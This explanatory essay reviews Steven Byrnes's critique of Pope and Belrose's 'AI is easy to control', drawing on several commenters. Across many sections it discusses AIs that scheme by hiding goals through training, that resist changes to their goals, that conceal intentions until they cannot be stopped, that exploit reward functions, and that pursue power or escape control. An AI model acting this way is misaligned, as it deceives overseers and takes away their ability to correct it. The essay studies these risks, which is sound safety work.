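# Steven Byrnes's critique of Pope and Belrose's "AI is easy to control"

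## What did Pope and Belrose argue?

"AI is easy to control" is an essay that Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published in late 2023 on their website, AI Optimists. It addresses the fear that people will lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) and humanity will die out as a result. Pope and Belrose put the chance of extinction at about 1%, "a tail risk worth considering" though not the world's main source of risk. Steven Byrnes, who studies humans' inborn drives to help make AI safe, replied on 1 December 2023 in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes finds many of the essay's claims plausible enough for AI that developers train like today's language models, but thinks the essay does not apply to other kinds.

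Pope was then a doctoral student in computer science. According to Oregon State University's February 2024 profile, *The conscience of AI*, Pope started out worried that AI's default path would end badly, but became less worried while doing research on language models. Pope still worries that governments and companies might use AI for censorship, a concern that also assumes AI can be controlled. EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists Belrose as Head of Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

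The essay defends two claims. The first is that developers can control an AI, meaning they can get it to behave as they intend by training it, prompting it or changing its internals. The second is that if strict control fails, say because an AI thinks faster than people can supervise, developers can still easily give it human values, which the field calls alignment. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, a critical post that quotes the essay at length, objects that this gets the worry slightly wrong. People fear a capable AI that doesn't share our values, and hardly anyone fears a superhuman AI that escapes control but does share them. If that is right, the essay's case depends mostly on the claim about alignment, which it treats as a fallback.

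### How developers make a language model

Pope and Belrose draw much of their evidence from large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. An LLM is a neural network, a very long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is random at first.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A program feeds the network a stretch of mostly human-written text, and the network computes a probability for every piece of text that might come next. If it gave probability p to the piece that really came next, its error is −ln p. A probability of 0.20 means an error of about 1.61, a probability of 0.25 an error of about 1.39, and certainty an error of zero. A procedure called backpropagation then works out, for each weight, how a tiny change in it would affect the error. Gradient descent uses the answer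 to shift all the weights slightly:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error for that weight

After many repetitions, the network is good at continuing text but is not yet a useful assistant, so developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns to act in ways that earn more of a numerical reward. In RLHF, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and that prediction serves as the reward. Byrnes regards RLHF as a finishing step and thinks most of an LLM's inclinations come from pretraining.

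### Changing the weights directly

The essay's central argument compares controlling AI with raising children. Parents cannot see which of a child's 86 billion neurons are firing, let alone adjust the 100 trillion or so connections between them. They can only set an example, reward and punish. Pope and Belrose find it striking how well this works, since most people adopt their culture's values and are reasonably kind. A developer, by contrast, can read and change every weight in a network with almost no effort. They argue that if crude methods mostly work on humans, precise ones should work better on AI. Belrose (2023) made an earlier version of this argument in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, a September post opposing a moratorium on AI research.

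Access alone would do little to support the argument. Someone with a terabyte of compiled program code can read and alter every bit of it and still struggle to make it do something new. Belrose granted this in a comment and said that a large part of the argument is differentiability, which lets one calculate which small change to each of a neural network's weights will improve the result. Given a trillion weights, Belrose said, it would be possible to retrain the network for many purposes. If there were reason to fear that the old network remained within the retrained one, one could train a fresh network on text generated by the retrained version, though this would be expensive.

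All this gives developers strong control over whatever they can measure. Sam Marks, commenting under Byrnes's reply, agreed that access to the weights is a real advantage over the human case, but worried about the difference between answers that look good to human evaluators and answers the evaluators actually want. If the reward depends on how good answers look, training may teach an AI to slip subtle errors past the people who grade it. Better access to the weights doesn't help with this, because it only helps developers maximize the reward they chose, which measures the wrong thing.

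### The quarrel over "white box"

Pope and Belrose call AIs "white boxes" and brains "black boxes", terms that caused much disagreement. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took a white box to be something one understands. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023), who admitted to having only skimmed the essay, replied that there is a huge gap between having an AI's weights and knowing what goes on in them, and that research on closing it is slow. Soares added that understanding an AI well enough to see how to align it would probably first show how to make it much more capable.

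Pope replied that Soares had "completely misunderstood the point". White-box optimisation means computing updates directly on the weights, and Pope claims that this controls a system better than black-box methods do, even for someone who doesn't understand its inner workings. With a black-box method, a person changes something from outside, looks at the result and tries again, as a parent does with a child. Belrose likewise thinks inexpensive gradient-based training is sufficient for good enough alignment, and calls interpretability research "icing on the cake".

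Pope is right that Soares's point doesn't refute the claim about optimisation. But the point still matters, because a developer who cannot interpret the result of training has to judge it by behaviour, and behaviour in tests is a weaker guide when the worry is about what an AI will do after the tests.

Some wanted to keep the term and some wanted to be rid of it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, as Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #41*, reported, favoured using "white box" the way other fields use it. Byrnes was sick of the argument and proposed dropping both terms for two facts that everybody could accept:

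- Anyone who trains an LLM can view all its billions of weights and perform gradient descent on them. Nobody can do that to a mouse brain, never mind a human one.
- If an LLM reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt, explaining in a satisfying way why it did not output "banana" might take decades. The designers of an aeroplane that pitches left in thin air could probably explain that fairly quickly.

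Not everyone agreed even on this. Kaj Sotala, another commenter on Byrnes's reply, guessed that a rigorous theory for such questions might arrive in under a decade. Byrnes thinks neither fact alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic, which seems sensible.

### Prompts, resets and jailbreaks

Changing the weights is one of several ways to control an AI. Pope had earlier divided the ways of controlling another mind into prompting, training and direct intervention in its thinking, and argued that each works better on AIs than on people.

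Pope uses "prompting" broadly to mean influencing what someone perceives in order to influence what they do, which includes threats, offers and arguments. An AI's developer controls all of its inputs, can try a thousand versions of a message without the AI knowing, and can often use the network's internals to find the most persuasive one. In training, the developer picks all the data, decides what earns reward, and can then test the result in millions of situations. People rarely attempt direct intervention on each other, and when they do, it is as crude as getting someone drunk to make them agreeable, whereas researchers routinely do it to AIs.

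Pope and Belrose also expect that research to go faster, because an experimenter can return an AI to its exact earlier state after each trial. Experiments would then be perfectly reproducible, and the AI would never get to adapt to the experimenters. Pope adds that a $50 million procedure that made one person perfectly obedient would be a bad investment, but the same procedure for an AI would pay off across all its copies.

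Soares doubts that simulated tests will fool a capable AI, because it would have many ways to tell a real opportunity from a staged one. Byrnes thinks control over inputs and resets matters less with an AI that reasons at length on its own and keeps learning as it does. Neither objection applies much to an LLM with frozen weights and modest abilities. Marks, too, is very optimistic about LLMs not much smarter than the smartest humans, but could not tell whether the essay was about those or about far smarter AI.

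The obvious contrary evidence in 2023 was the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a chatbot to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Pope and Belrose reply that a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. Pope compares the situation to a ping-pong match, in which developers push the model one way, users push it back, and nobody watching would conclude that the ball has an inner tendency to reverse direction. Marks was unpersuaded, because the developer wanted a model that would never say racist things whatever the input, and a little pressure from a user was enough to defeat that. Both descriptions seem correct. Jailbreaks show that somebody can steer the model, which is enough for Pope's argument against the idea of an AI with a will of its own, but they don't show that the developer can keep control when others want to steer it differently. *Some quick thoughts* says that people worried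 about extinction never based their case on jailbreaks.

### The secret murder plot

Pope and Belrose argue that training will remove what the field calls scheming, where an AI behaves well for now while secretly planning to kill its makers. They say gradient descent will "notice" the plan, because the plan is part of the computation and gradient descent can adjust every part of the computation. Since the circuitry that does the plotting doesn't improve performance, training will repurpose it for something that does. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* supplies the missing premise that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that performs well, and that plotting murder doesn't help an AI get good marks from human graders.

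*Some quick thoughts* calls this false, because an AI that wants something unrelated to human welfare will score well if it understands that it must do so to get through training. The hidden goal is then the reason for the good performance, not idle circuitry, and gradient descent will improve the AI's skill at scoring without changing what the AI ultimately wants.

A small thought experiment shows where the disagreement sits. Take two networks that give identical answers on every training example, one because it wants to help and the other because it is biding its time. Their error is the same, so the error gives gradient descent no reason to turn the schemer into the helper. Any push in that direction has to come from some further tendency of training, such as the preference for simplicity. The murder-plot argument is therefore only as good as the assumption that scheming is a complicated,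 wasteful way to get good marks. That may well be true of many networks. (Byrnes objects from another side, that people can nurse a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it.)

Belrose and Pope returned to scheming in February 2024 with *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They argue that a plot is unlikely to form in the first place, and don't repeat the claim that training would dismantle one. The researcher Joe Carlsmith had presented an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, because a great many goals would lead an AI to scheme and only a few specific ones would make it honestly helpful. Belrose and Pope answer with a parody of this argument. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Of all the functions that get those 992 right, the share that also get at least half of the rest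 right is too small for standard software to compute. By Carlsmith's logic, the network should have only memorized its examples, but it learned to add.

Pope and Belrose also give reasons why training might be biased against scheming in particular. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. They also say that deep networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle cue. Pope and Belrose put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at "perhaps 0.1% or less".

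The parody works against a naive count but less well against a weighted one. As readers of Belrose and Pope pointed out, more settings of a network's weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so a count that allows for this also predicts successful addition. Counting can't settle the remaining question of which goals are simple for a network to acquire.

### Simple values, learned early

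Pope and Belrose argue that human values cannot be very complex, because almost everyone in a society understands them and children learn them within a few years. By contrast, specialists can divide chemistry among themselves, so nobody has to know all of it. They conclude that an AI should learn values early, and that an AI that learns morality first "will want to help us ensure it stays moral" as its power grows.

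Soares thought this claim confused an AI that knows what people want with one that cares about it. Pope answered that the claim was about the order of learning. He argued that human values are easy to learn and easy to "hook up to decision making", so on any natural path an aligned AI comes before one that could destroy civilisation by itself. Another reader replied that the essay's examples were of models judging right and wrong, which is closer to knowing than to caring.

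### Each generation controls the next

Pope and Belrose extend their claim to superhuman AI. They argue that each generation of controllable AIs, starting with present systems, can help control the next, and they see no point at which this must stop.

The argument has the form of a mathematical induction, so it depends on what each generation of AI passes on to the next. Ryan Greenblatt, in a comment under Byrnes's reply, accepted it if each generation can make sure that its successor is aligned in a fairly strong sense. With a weaker kind of control, it can fail. For example, people might use monitoring and audits to keep generation N+1 from causing a catastrophe while getting a lot of useful work out of it. All the AIs smarter than humans might still be schemers, waiting for tasks too hard for a human to check, at which point the induction would fail. Marks suspected that this was the biggest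 point of disagreement with Pope and Belrose, and asked for an argument beyond the feeling that gradual improvement should work.

The optimism about control also depends on each new AI being only modestly more capable than the last. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* attributes almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to sudden jumps in ability, where a new system would be much smarter than its makers and all their trusted AIs put together, and nobody could correct it in time. Belrose expects gradual progress by default, partly because each further improvement in a network takes disproportionately more computing power.

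## Do the arguments apply to AI that learns like a brain?

Byrnes mainly objects that Pope and Belrose draw conclusions about powerful AI in general from LLMs. Byrnes expects the most powerful AI to be of another kind, brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of things people can do). *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, the opening post of Byrnes's series on the subject, defines brain-like AGI as algorithms broadly similar to the key ingredients of human intelligence. Nobody has built brain-like AGI. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes predicts that the change from LLMs to brain-like AGI will be much bigger than the switch to transformers, the type of network behind today's LLMs.

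### How a brain-like AI would work

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of actor-critic model-based RL, and *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes brain-like AGI as a variation on it that nobody has invented yet. Such a system has four main parts:

- The world model predicts what will happen, including what would follow from an action. It improves by comparing its predictions with what the AI then observes.
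- The actor proposes what to do or think next.
- The critic puts a number on each proposal, estimating how well it will turn out.
- The reward function determines how well things are actually going. In people, innate drives such as hunger and pain do this job. In an AI, programmers would write it.

Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold downstairs and thinking of a cosy sweater. The world model predicts that the sweater will be warm and the critic gives the plan a high value, so the person starts climbing the stairs. The person gets no reward for the next thirty seconds and keeps going only because of the critic's estimate. Once the sweater is on, the warmth brings a real reward, and the critic adjusts its estimate to fit. If the critic had given the plan a low value, the person would have dropped it and thought of something else.

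*The sweet lesson of neuroscience*, in Asterisk magazine, describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the world model, actor and critic, which start with no knowledge. The reward function is part of the steering subsystem, which is mostly inborn.

The learned parts keep changing for as long as the system runs, which researchers call online learning. Byrnes imagines a person staring into space for ten minutes, thinking about a hard science question before answering it. What the brain learns in the first five minutes changes its connections, and the thinking in the next five depends on those changes. An LLM's weights stay fixed while it works on a question, so anything it figures out along the way has to go into the text it is processing.

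### Can a desire stay secret for years?

Byrnes responds to the murder-plot argument by pointing out that people can think millions of thoughts over the years without their brains overwriting a secret desire. So at least one step of the argument must fail for brains. In 2023, Byrnes guessed that the desires of an actor-critic system change mainly through temporal-difference (TD) learning, "a much cruder tool than gradient descent".

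TD learning corrects each of the critic's estimates using the reward that arrives and the estimate that comes next. If V(s) is the value of the present situation or thought, V(s′) the value of the next one and r the reward in between, the error is:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The critic then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new evidence:

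new V(s) = V(s) + α × δ

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

There is good evidence that brains do something like this. The Transmitter's *What is intelligence* describes experiments in which monkeys saw a visual cue and then got a treat. Once they had learned the connection, their dopamine neurons released extra dopamine at the cue but no extra at the treat. If the treat didn't come, the neurons went quieter than usual. Peter Dayan and Read Montague realised that dopamine behaved like a TD error. With γ = 1 and a treat worth 1, the formula gives the same pattern. The cue is unexpected, so δ = 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The treat is expected, so δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A missing treat gives δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

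Now take a secret desire with a value of 5. The person thinks about it and moves on to a related thought, say a daydream about getting away with it, which also has a value of 5. Nothing good or bad happens, so r = 0. With γ = 1:

δ = 0 + 5 − 5 = 0

The desire keeps its full value no matter how often the person returns to it. Suppose instead that a pang of guilt makes r = −2. Then δ = −2, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the value falls only to 4.8. Repetition would never bring it below 3 as long as the daydream kept its value of 5.

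I chose a daydream because the result depends on which thought comes next. If the desire led to a thought worth nothing, δ would be −5 and the value would drop to 4.5. After twenty such episodes, it would be about 0.6. Real trains of thought are constantly interrupted, so plain TD learning should wear away most desires. Byrnes has since proposed that the brain skips the update when something unrelated interrupts. For example, a phone alarm during a maths problem is no evidence about whether the last step was a good idea. That seems plausible, but it means that whether a secret desire survives depends on details of the learning rule that nobody has settled.

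Belrose was confused by the objection, and asked why anyone should expect the human reward system to overwrite all secret desires, and how anyone knows that it doesn't. The question has some force, because a secret desire can be compatible with innate drives. An accountant's secret longing to paint, for example, doesn't work against those drives, which probably helped to create it. Pope and Belrose, by contrast, had in mind a plot that does nothing to improve an AI's performance. But if learning systems can leave secret desires alone, their essay needs an explanation of why gradient descent wouldn't do the same.

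Byrnes's explanation needs correcting too, because TD learning and gradient descent aren't rivals. In modern RL the critic is usually a neural network, and the program computes TD updates by gradient descent:

new weight = old weight + α × δ × slope of V(s) for that weight

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* also allows that updates to a brain-like AI's desires could be as finely calculated as any LLM's. It describes the learning algorithm as a demon who keeps adjusting an agent's desires to match the rewards, and one of the demon's options is backpropagation through the network that holds the desires.

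Pretraining updates a model by checking every prediction against real text, whereas TD learning checks one estimate against another until a reward arrives. That reward usually depends only on what the AI does, not on plans it never acts on. Byrnes calls such rewards "behaviorist" in *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of the same series, last revised in January 2026. Nearly all reward functions in RL research are behaviorist, including those for winning at chess or balancing a pole.

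An LLM that schemes has the same advantage, though, if it gives the same answers as an honest one. Byrnes's objection is therefore still a reason to distrust the murder-plot argument, but he is wrong to blame the crudeness of TD learning. *Perils* even warns of the opposite failure, in which learning fits an AI's motivations to the reward function so well that the AI exploits the function's mistakes, for example by forcing people to give it good feedback. The two worries are compatible, because training can precisely shape whatever affects the reward without constraining anything else.

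### Discoveries made in thought

"AI is easy to control" emphasizes that developers have full control over what an AI perceives. Byrnes replies that a person can lie in bed thinking about string theory and work out something important. If a future AI can do that, controlling its inputs may not give developers much control over it.

Belrose called this "a pretty weak argument", since Byrnes doesn't deny that developers have full sensory control over AIs and that nobody has it over humans. Belrose added that while an AI is thinking, a developer can also cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language, or return it to an earlier state.

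Stopping and resetting would work on any AI that runs as ordinary software on its developer's machines. But people would want a brain-like AI largely because it can work things out over long stretches, and a developer who keeps interrupting it loses some of that benefit. Forcing an explanation is less reliable. A brain-like AI's thoughts would be patterns in a learned world model, so an explanation in English would be one more action, which the AI chooses because the critic predicts a good outcome.

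*The technical alignment problem* describes a further difficulty. The critic learns from thoughts the AI has already had, but a large part of intelligence is having new ones. An AI might think for the first time of a new invention, of killing its operator or of hacking its own reward signal. The critic then has to value the idea by matching parts of it to older thoughts, and it can easily get this wrong. Such a thought can arise without any unusual input, so a developer who had vetted every input could still be surprised.

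I think control over inputs is a real advantage, as Belrose argues, but a smaller one for an AI that learns like a brain, as Byrnes argues. How much smaller depends on how well developers can read the AI's thoughts, which neither tried to settle here.

### Tests on an AI that keeps learning

Byrnes also doubts how much developers could learn from the essay's experiments, in which they can reset the AI. A brain-like AI changes its weights whenever it does anything, even reading the morning newspaper. The earlier experiments are then "invalid (or at least, open to question)", because they tested a slightly different AI.

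Belrose would include online learning in the experiments by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and seeing what happens. Belrose granted that online learning is less stable than training on a fixed dataset, but pointed out that instability makes an AI less capable as well as less aligned. Byrnes would need a specific argument that instability harms alignment much more than capability, and in ways that developers wouldn't notice.

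Kaj Sotala thought the newspaper example was exaggerated. Sotala argued that if someone had spent a year watching everything Sotala did, with direct access to Sotala's mind and the power to reset Sotala's memory between experiments, one newspaper wouldn't make all of that person's predictions worthless. Competent experimenters would also have studied what sort of news might change Sotala in a major way. Sotala added that learning how much AGI might transform the world had not changed how they walked or brushed their teeth, and had barely changed what kinds of people they felt safe around.

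Byrnes conceded that the newspaper would probably be fine for a human, unless it set off an existential crisis or the reader tried a highly addictive substance along with it. Byrnes said the relevant comparison is whether a person's values can change "over the course of years". To explain why an AI would need to learn for so long, Byrnes imagined a world where anyone could instantly clone an adult. Employers still couldn't get a ready-made expert for every job, because there are too many combinations of skills. For example, they wouldn't find someone to clone who already knew about rural Florida zoning laws, anti-lock brakes and hurricane preparedness. They would instead clone capable generalists, who would learn the rest at work, as the founder of a start-up does, and never stop learning. Byrnes expects the same of AI, and so distrusts any plan that tests an AI in a standard way and then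 assumes it will stay much the same wherever it is used.

This answers Sotala well but Belrose only partly, because developers could run longer tests. They could let copies of an AI learn for the equivalent of several years in simulation, if the computing were cheap enough. But the tests would have to cover the jobs the AI will actually do, which Byrnes says are almost endlessly varied. *The technical alignment problem* gives an example of what such tests might miss. An AI has been scrupulously helpful for seven years, and people have been giving it more and more autonomy. It then reads a new philosophy book, becomes convinced that everything has a mind, and no longer values human lives above rocks. The story is fanciful, but the developers would have had no obvious reason to test how the AI would react to that book.

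The same chapter comes closer to the specific argument Belrose asked for. The critic starts out random, so its values have to change for the AI to acquire any motivation. But an AI that already has goals usually has a reason to stop people changing them, because it will achieve less of what it now wants if it later wants something else. Early in training, it is too incompetent to interfere. Once it can, safety depends on its already wanting people to be able to correct it. It has no similar reason to resist becoming more capable, since that helps with almost any goal. Online learning could therefore harm alignment more than capability.

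Byrnes also suggests why developers might not notice the problem. When an RL system does something researchers don't like, they now switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes thinks this will work until an AI can plan around it, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. The AI might then hide its intentions until nobody could stop it.

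This argument is incomplete because it requires the AI to have already acquired a bad goal and the ability to conceal it. Online learning can also correct mistakes. If the critic overrates a bad plan and the AI carries it out, the disappointing reward lowers the critic's rating of the plan, though this comes too late if the action can't be undone. Still, this is the strongest of the five objections. When an AI keeps learning, testing it now gives weaker evidence of how it will behave later. Developers can reduce this problem by testing for longer, but they can't remove it.

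### Expectations and desires

Byrnes says that brains have a clean distinction between expectations and desires built into their algorithms. In the system described above, the world model holds the expectations and the critic holds the desires, and they learn from different signals. An LLM fresh from pretraining only predicts text, and its code makes no distinction between expecting an "a" and wanting one. (Byrnes allows that some such distinction might emerge inside the network, but calls that complicated and controversial.)

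Belrose basically denies that brains cleanly separate beliefs from desires, arguing that people mix the two up all the time and that neuroscientists know it. Sotala gives an example from police psychology. Under extreme stress, an officer who has fixated on the idea that they might have to shoot may do so even after the suspect has surrendered. The officer seems to act out a prediction without wanting the result.

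Belrose's evidence doesn't refute Byrnes's claim, because the evidence is about how people behave and the claim is about how the parts of the system learn. Separate parts can still influence each other. In Byrnes's account of the brain, for instance, pleasant thoughts tend to stay in mind and unpleasant ones tend to go, which by itself would produce a good deal of wishful thinking. The evidence does, however, make the word "clean" hard to defend for whole human beings. Byrnes also told Sotala that asking whether the brain contains some LLM-like prediction isn't very helpful, since safety depends on the whole algorithm.

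The separation of expectations from desires seems relevant to safety, although Belrose saw no such relevance in the differences Byrnes listed between how brains and LLMs imitate people. If an AI's predictions and desires are trained separately, it can understand human values perfectly without sharing them. *The technical alignment problem* quotes a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive and announce that they created us and meant us to eat our children. We would understand their intentions perfectly well and fight them. To apply their argument that AIs will learn human values early to a brain-like AI, Pope and Belrose would have to show that the critic learns those values, not just that the AI predicts moral judgements well.

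### "We are the innate reward system"

Pope and Belrose write that, for AIs, "we are the innate reward system". Byrnes had no idea how to interpret this for brain-like AGI, and wasn't quite sure what it meant even for LLMs. Belrose explained that it just means developers directly update the AI's neural circuitry with white-box optimisers, which would also be true of brain-like AGI.

Belrose's explanation makes the claim clear and probably true, but it describes the optimiser rather than the reward function. In a brain-like AI, the reward function supplies the reward, r, and the optimiser uses r to change the weights. Developers would write the reward function too, but it would then run by itself through millions of thoughts that no human sees. They could have an excellent optimiser and still not know what reward function to write.

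Byrnes's complaint about the sentence is therefore valid but minor. A developer can edit the weights of either kind of AI, and the important question is which reward function would produce good motives.

### Should Pope and Belrose disavow the essay?

Byrnes understood Pope and Belrose to expect that the most powerful AI will be trained much like today's LLMs. Byrnes did not fault them for this, but objected that the essay never mentions the assumption. Some people are trying to build powerful AI by different methods, and Byrnes said they were reading the essay as further confirmation that their work is practically free of risk. Byrnes therefore asked Pope and Belrose to state, clearly and repeatedly, that they disavow the essay if the most powerful AI turns out to be trained in a meaningfully different way. They would lose nothing by saying this if they were sure that it won't be.

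"Disavow" is a strong word, and Byrnes later clarified that disavowing the essay would not mean conceding that AI is hard to control. Pope and Belrose could still argue that AI that learns like a brain will be easy to control too, but they would need a new essay.

Belrose, who had not consulted Pope, disagreed in a comment under the post: "I flatly deny that our arguments depend on AGI being anything like an LLM." Belrose said the arguments hold in a very wide range of cases, as long as developers align the AI by white-box optimisation and don't rely on carrot-and-stick incentives or prompts. Belrose added that even with prompts alone, people would be better placed than they are with other humans, because they could run many controlled experiments. Another commenter, Seth Herd, sided with Byrnes, saying that Pope seemed to be talking mainly about LLMs and that discussions of alignment often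 go wrong because people have different kinds of AI in mind and don't say which.

Belrose's condition is harder to apply than it sounds. RL on a brain-like AI would count as white-box optimisation, because a program computes the change to each weight. But the program computes those changes from a reward for behaviour, which is much like a carrot or a stick. Although the way the AI learns from the reward is precise, the developers still have to choose a reward that teaches it the right thing.

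It is too sweeping to deny that the arguments apply to brain-like AI. Its developers could read its weights, copy it, reset it and train it by gradient descent, so the arguments that rest only on those facts still apply. The claim that training will dismantle a secret plot applies only with an explanation of how the plot would affect the reward, and the case for relying on tests needs an explanation of what the AI will learn after them. Belrose sketches a reply about the tests in a comment, but Byrnes was right that the full argument would take another essay.

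## Do human upbringing and human history support the 1% estimate?

Pope and Belrose also argue from people, the one kind of general intelligence that already exists. They compare training an AI to raising a child, where parents' crude tools mostly work. In reply to Byrnes, Belrose added that good people have kept bad ones more or less under control for millennia. Neither argument is specific to language models, so both could support the 1% estimate even if Byrnes is right about the AI that comes after language models.

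### What makes children kind?

Pope and Belrose acknowledge that upbringing is unreliable. Many people are selfish when they can get away with it, and children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents tell them just to rebel. Byrnes thinks Pope and Belrose conflate two different explanations of why upbringing mostly works.

Byrnes leans towards the view that people have innate drives that make them want, at least to some extent, to be kind, fit into their culture and imitate role models. The alternative is that parents and society gradually shape children into kind adults through rewards, punishments and control over what they experience. Parents can ruin a child, for example by starving it or exposing it to lead dust. But Byrnes finds it almost as absurd to say that we shape children into kind adults as to say that we shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts, because he credits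 evolution with both.

Byrnes gives the grounds for this in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*. Genes predict much of people's personalities, and parenting makes little difference, except in cases of abuse and neglect. He also believes that people learn their goals and preferences during their lives, through model-based RL that starts from scratch. The two beliefs are compatible if genes shape the reward function, because children who find the same things pleasant and painful will tend to learn similar preferences. Seth Herd, commenting on Byrnes's post, cited sociopaths with normal upbringings as evidence that the inborn part matters.

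This evidence comes from comparing people raised in ordinary homes. Nearly all such homes teach children not to hit each other, so the comparison can't show the effect of that shared teaching. The evidence also concerns parents, whereas Pope and Belrose mean culture as well, and cultures have changed their values much faster than genes change. Both explanations are probably partly true.

Even so, Byrnes's point weakens the comparison with AI. Parents start with a child who already cares about approval and other people's pain, while developers start with random weights. If parents' crude tools work only because evolution has prepared the child, their success is weak evidence about how well better tools will work on AI.

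The social part of upbringing may not carry over to AIs either. Sam Marks guessed that people come to value cooperation with humans partly because they have to deal with many humans about as capable as themselves. AIs will deal with many other AIs, so they might learn by the same process to care about each other and not about us.

### A simple solution that nobody knows

Pope and Belrose emphasize that innate drives are fairly simple. Byrnes agrees that they are simple compared with a large trained network, but he thinks the drives behind compassion and similar traits would probably fill hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program). He also thinks nobody knows what those lines are, so the drives' simplicity doesn't help.

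Kaj Sotala suggested that simplicity might still matter, because if researchers can experiment on AIs and see inside them, they should need less theory and less trial and error to reproduce simple drives than complex ones.

Sotala's argument works if experiments on AIs can show researchers when a drive is nearly right. A safe with a six-digit code illustrates why this feedback matters. The code is short, but a thief may have to try a million combinations. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, sixty tries are enough. Better behaviour is an unreliable sign that a drive is nearly right, because an AI can behave better for the wrong reasons.

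Byrnes guesses that Pope and Belrose may also be arguing that the reward in RLHF approximates innate drives, and that simple drives should be easy to approximate with so many adjustable weights and so much data. He rejects the premise because RLHF approximates the preferences of human adults, which are related to innate drives but distinct from them. For example, the innate drive behind laughter might involve certain hormone levels and little-studied signals in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. An adult's sense of humour develops as that drive operates through years of experience. People who compare a chatbot's jokes are reporting their sense of humour, so we can learn almost nothing about the hypothalamus from their choices.

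Byrnes does not offer this as an argument for doom, and he might agree that RLHF captures adult preferences well. That could be enough for a language model, since a developer who can copy those preferences doesn't need to know how people acquire them. But Pope and Belrose would have to argue for this directly, and the simplicity of innate drives wouldn't help them.

### What happens if the reward is wrong?

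A commenter called Noosphere89 thought the story about innate drives was only weakly true, arguing that genes give people a rough starting point and people learn most of their values during their lives, so an AI could learn them too. Byrnes replied that this left out the reward function. AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself, can become superhumanly good at winning at Go, but the same network with the same starting weights will become superhumanly good at losing if its programmers reverse the reward.

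Byrnes then spelled out the analogy using chess:

- AlphaZero's reward is very simple: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Its learned judgements about which positions are good contain millions of bits of information.
- The human reward function might take dozens to hundreds of lines, while an adult's preferences also contain at least millions of bits.
- Changing AlphaZero's reward would produce wildly different judgements, so changing a newborn's innate reward function should produce an adult with wildly different preferences.

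Values can therefore be almost entirely learned and still depend on the reward function. Byrnes asked Noosphere89 to write down the reward function they would give a brain-like AI.

Noosphere89 accepted the AlphaZero example but thought it unrepresentative, and expected brains to tolerate much smaller changes. The objection is fair, because reversing a reward is about the most drastic change possible. Noosphere89 also argued that evolution seems to have found suitable drives easily, so many other reward functions would probably work too. But evolution tested its reward functions on whole lives, over very many generations, and developers can't risk many failures with an AI that could take over. Herd's example of sociopaths also suggests that inborn differences within one species can remove most of a person's compassion.

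Noosphere89 did not supply a reward function at first, saying it was enough for a simple one to exist. If the honest and deceptive solutions differ by at most about a thousand bits, a little data should distinguish them, but only if it includes situations where the two behave differently.

Noosphere89 later made a fuller proposal, in which the training data matter more than the algorithm. Developers would learn the reward function from labelled examples, including many artificial ones that show an AI behaving well even when humans behave badly. Other examples would lead misaligned AIs to reveal themselves safely, early in training, before they could deceive anyone. Noosphere89 thought that even a sociopath would turn out much better if someone completely controlled what they learned from.

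Byrnes thought this might make sense for an LLM but not for a brain-like AI, because the reward depends on what the AI does, not why it does it. If developers reward an AI for confessing to a plot, it will probably learn to confess whether or not there is one. If they demand proof, it may keep making small plots to confess while hiding others. To reward honest reports of its intentions, they would have to check the reports against the intentions, which they can't read.

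Better data would therefore help with everything the reward can measure, which may be a lot. Noosphere89's proposal still needs some way to measure motives. If researchers learned to read motives reliably from an AI's internals, they could include them in the reward, and Byrnes's objection would be much weaker.

### Takeover despite an easy solution

Even if Pope and Belrose are right that there is an easy technical way to control AI, Byrnes would still consider a catastrophic takeover likely, because some people won't use it. The danger is an AI that wants something in the world as badly as Elon Musk wants a colony on Mars, and that invents new ways to get it. If that desire is stronger than its habit of obedience and the AI is capable enough, Byrnes expects it to escape human control permanently. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch you off,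 an idea called instrumental convergence.

Byrnes gives six reasons why someone might build such an AI:

- People have been trying to since the field began.
- People who badly want better solar cells, victory in a war, money or fame may decide that the best way to get it is an AI that wants it too.
- More and more people may feel that it is wrong to make only subservient AIs with no aspirations of their own.
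- Some people believe that a catastrophe is impossible, or trust a safeguard that won't work.
- A few want AI to be as capable and independent as possible even if humanity dies out, because they see it as the next step of evolution.
- Some people do things just to see what happens. In 2023, for example, someone set up an AI agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity.

Byrnes therefore expects a future with both well-supervised AIs and ruthless ones that seek power. The outcome would depend on factors such as regulation and whether attack is easier than defence. Byrnes leans towards thinking humanity won't survive, but grants that reasonable people can disagree. However, Byrnes doesn't believe anyone can think carefully about this and still put the chance of a takeover as low as 1%.

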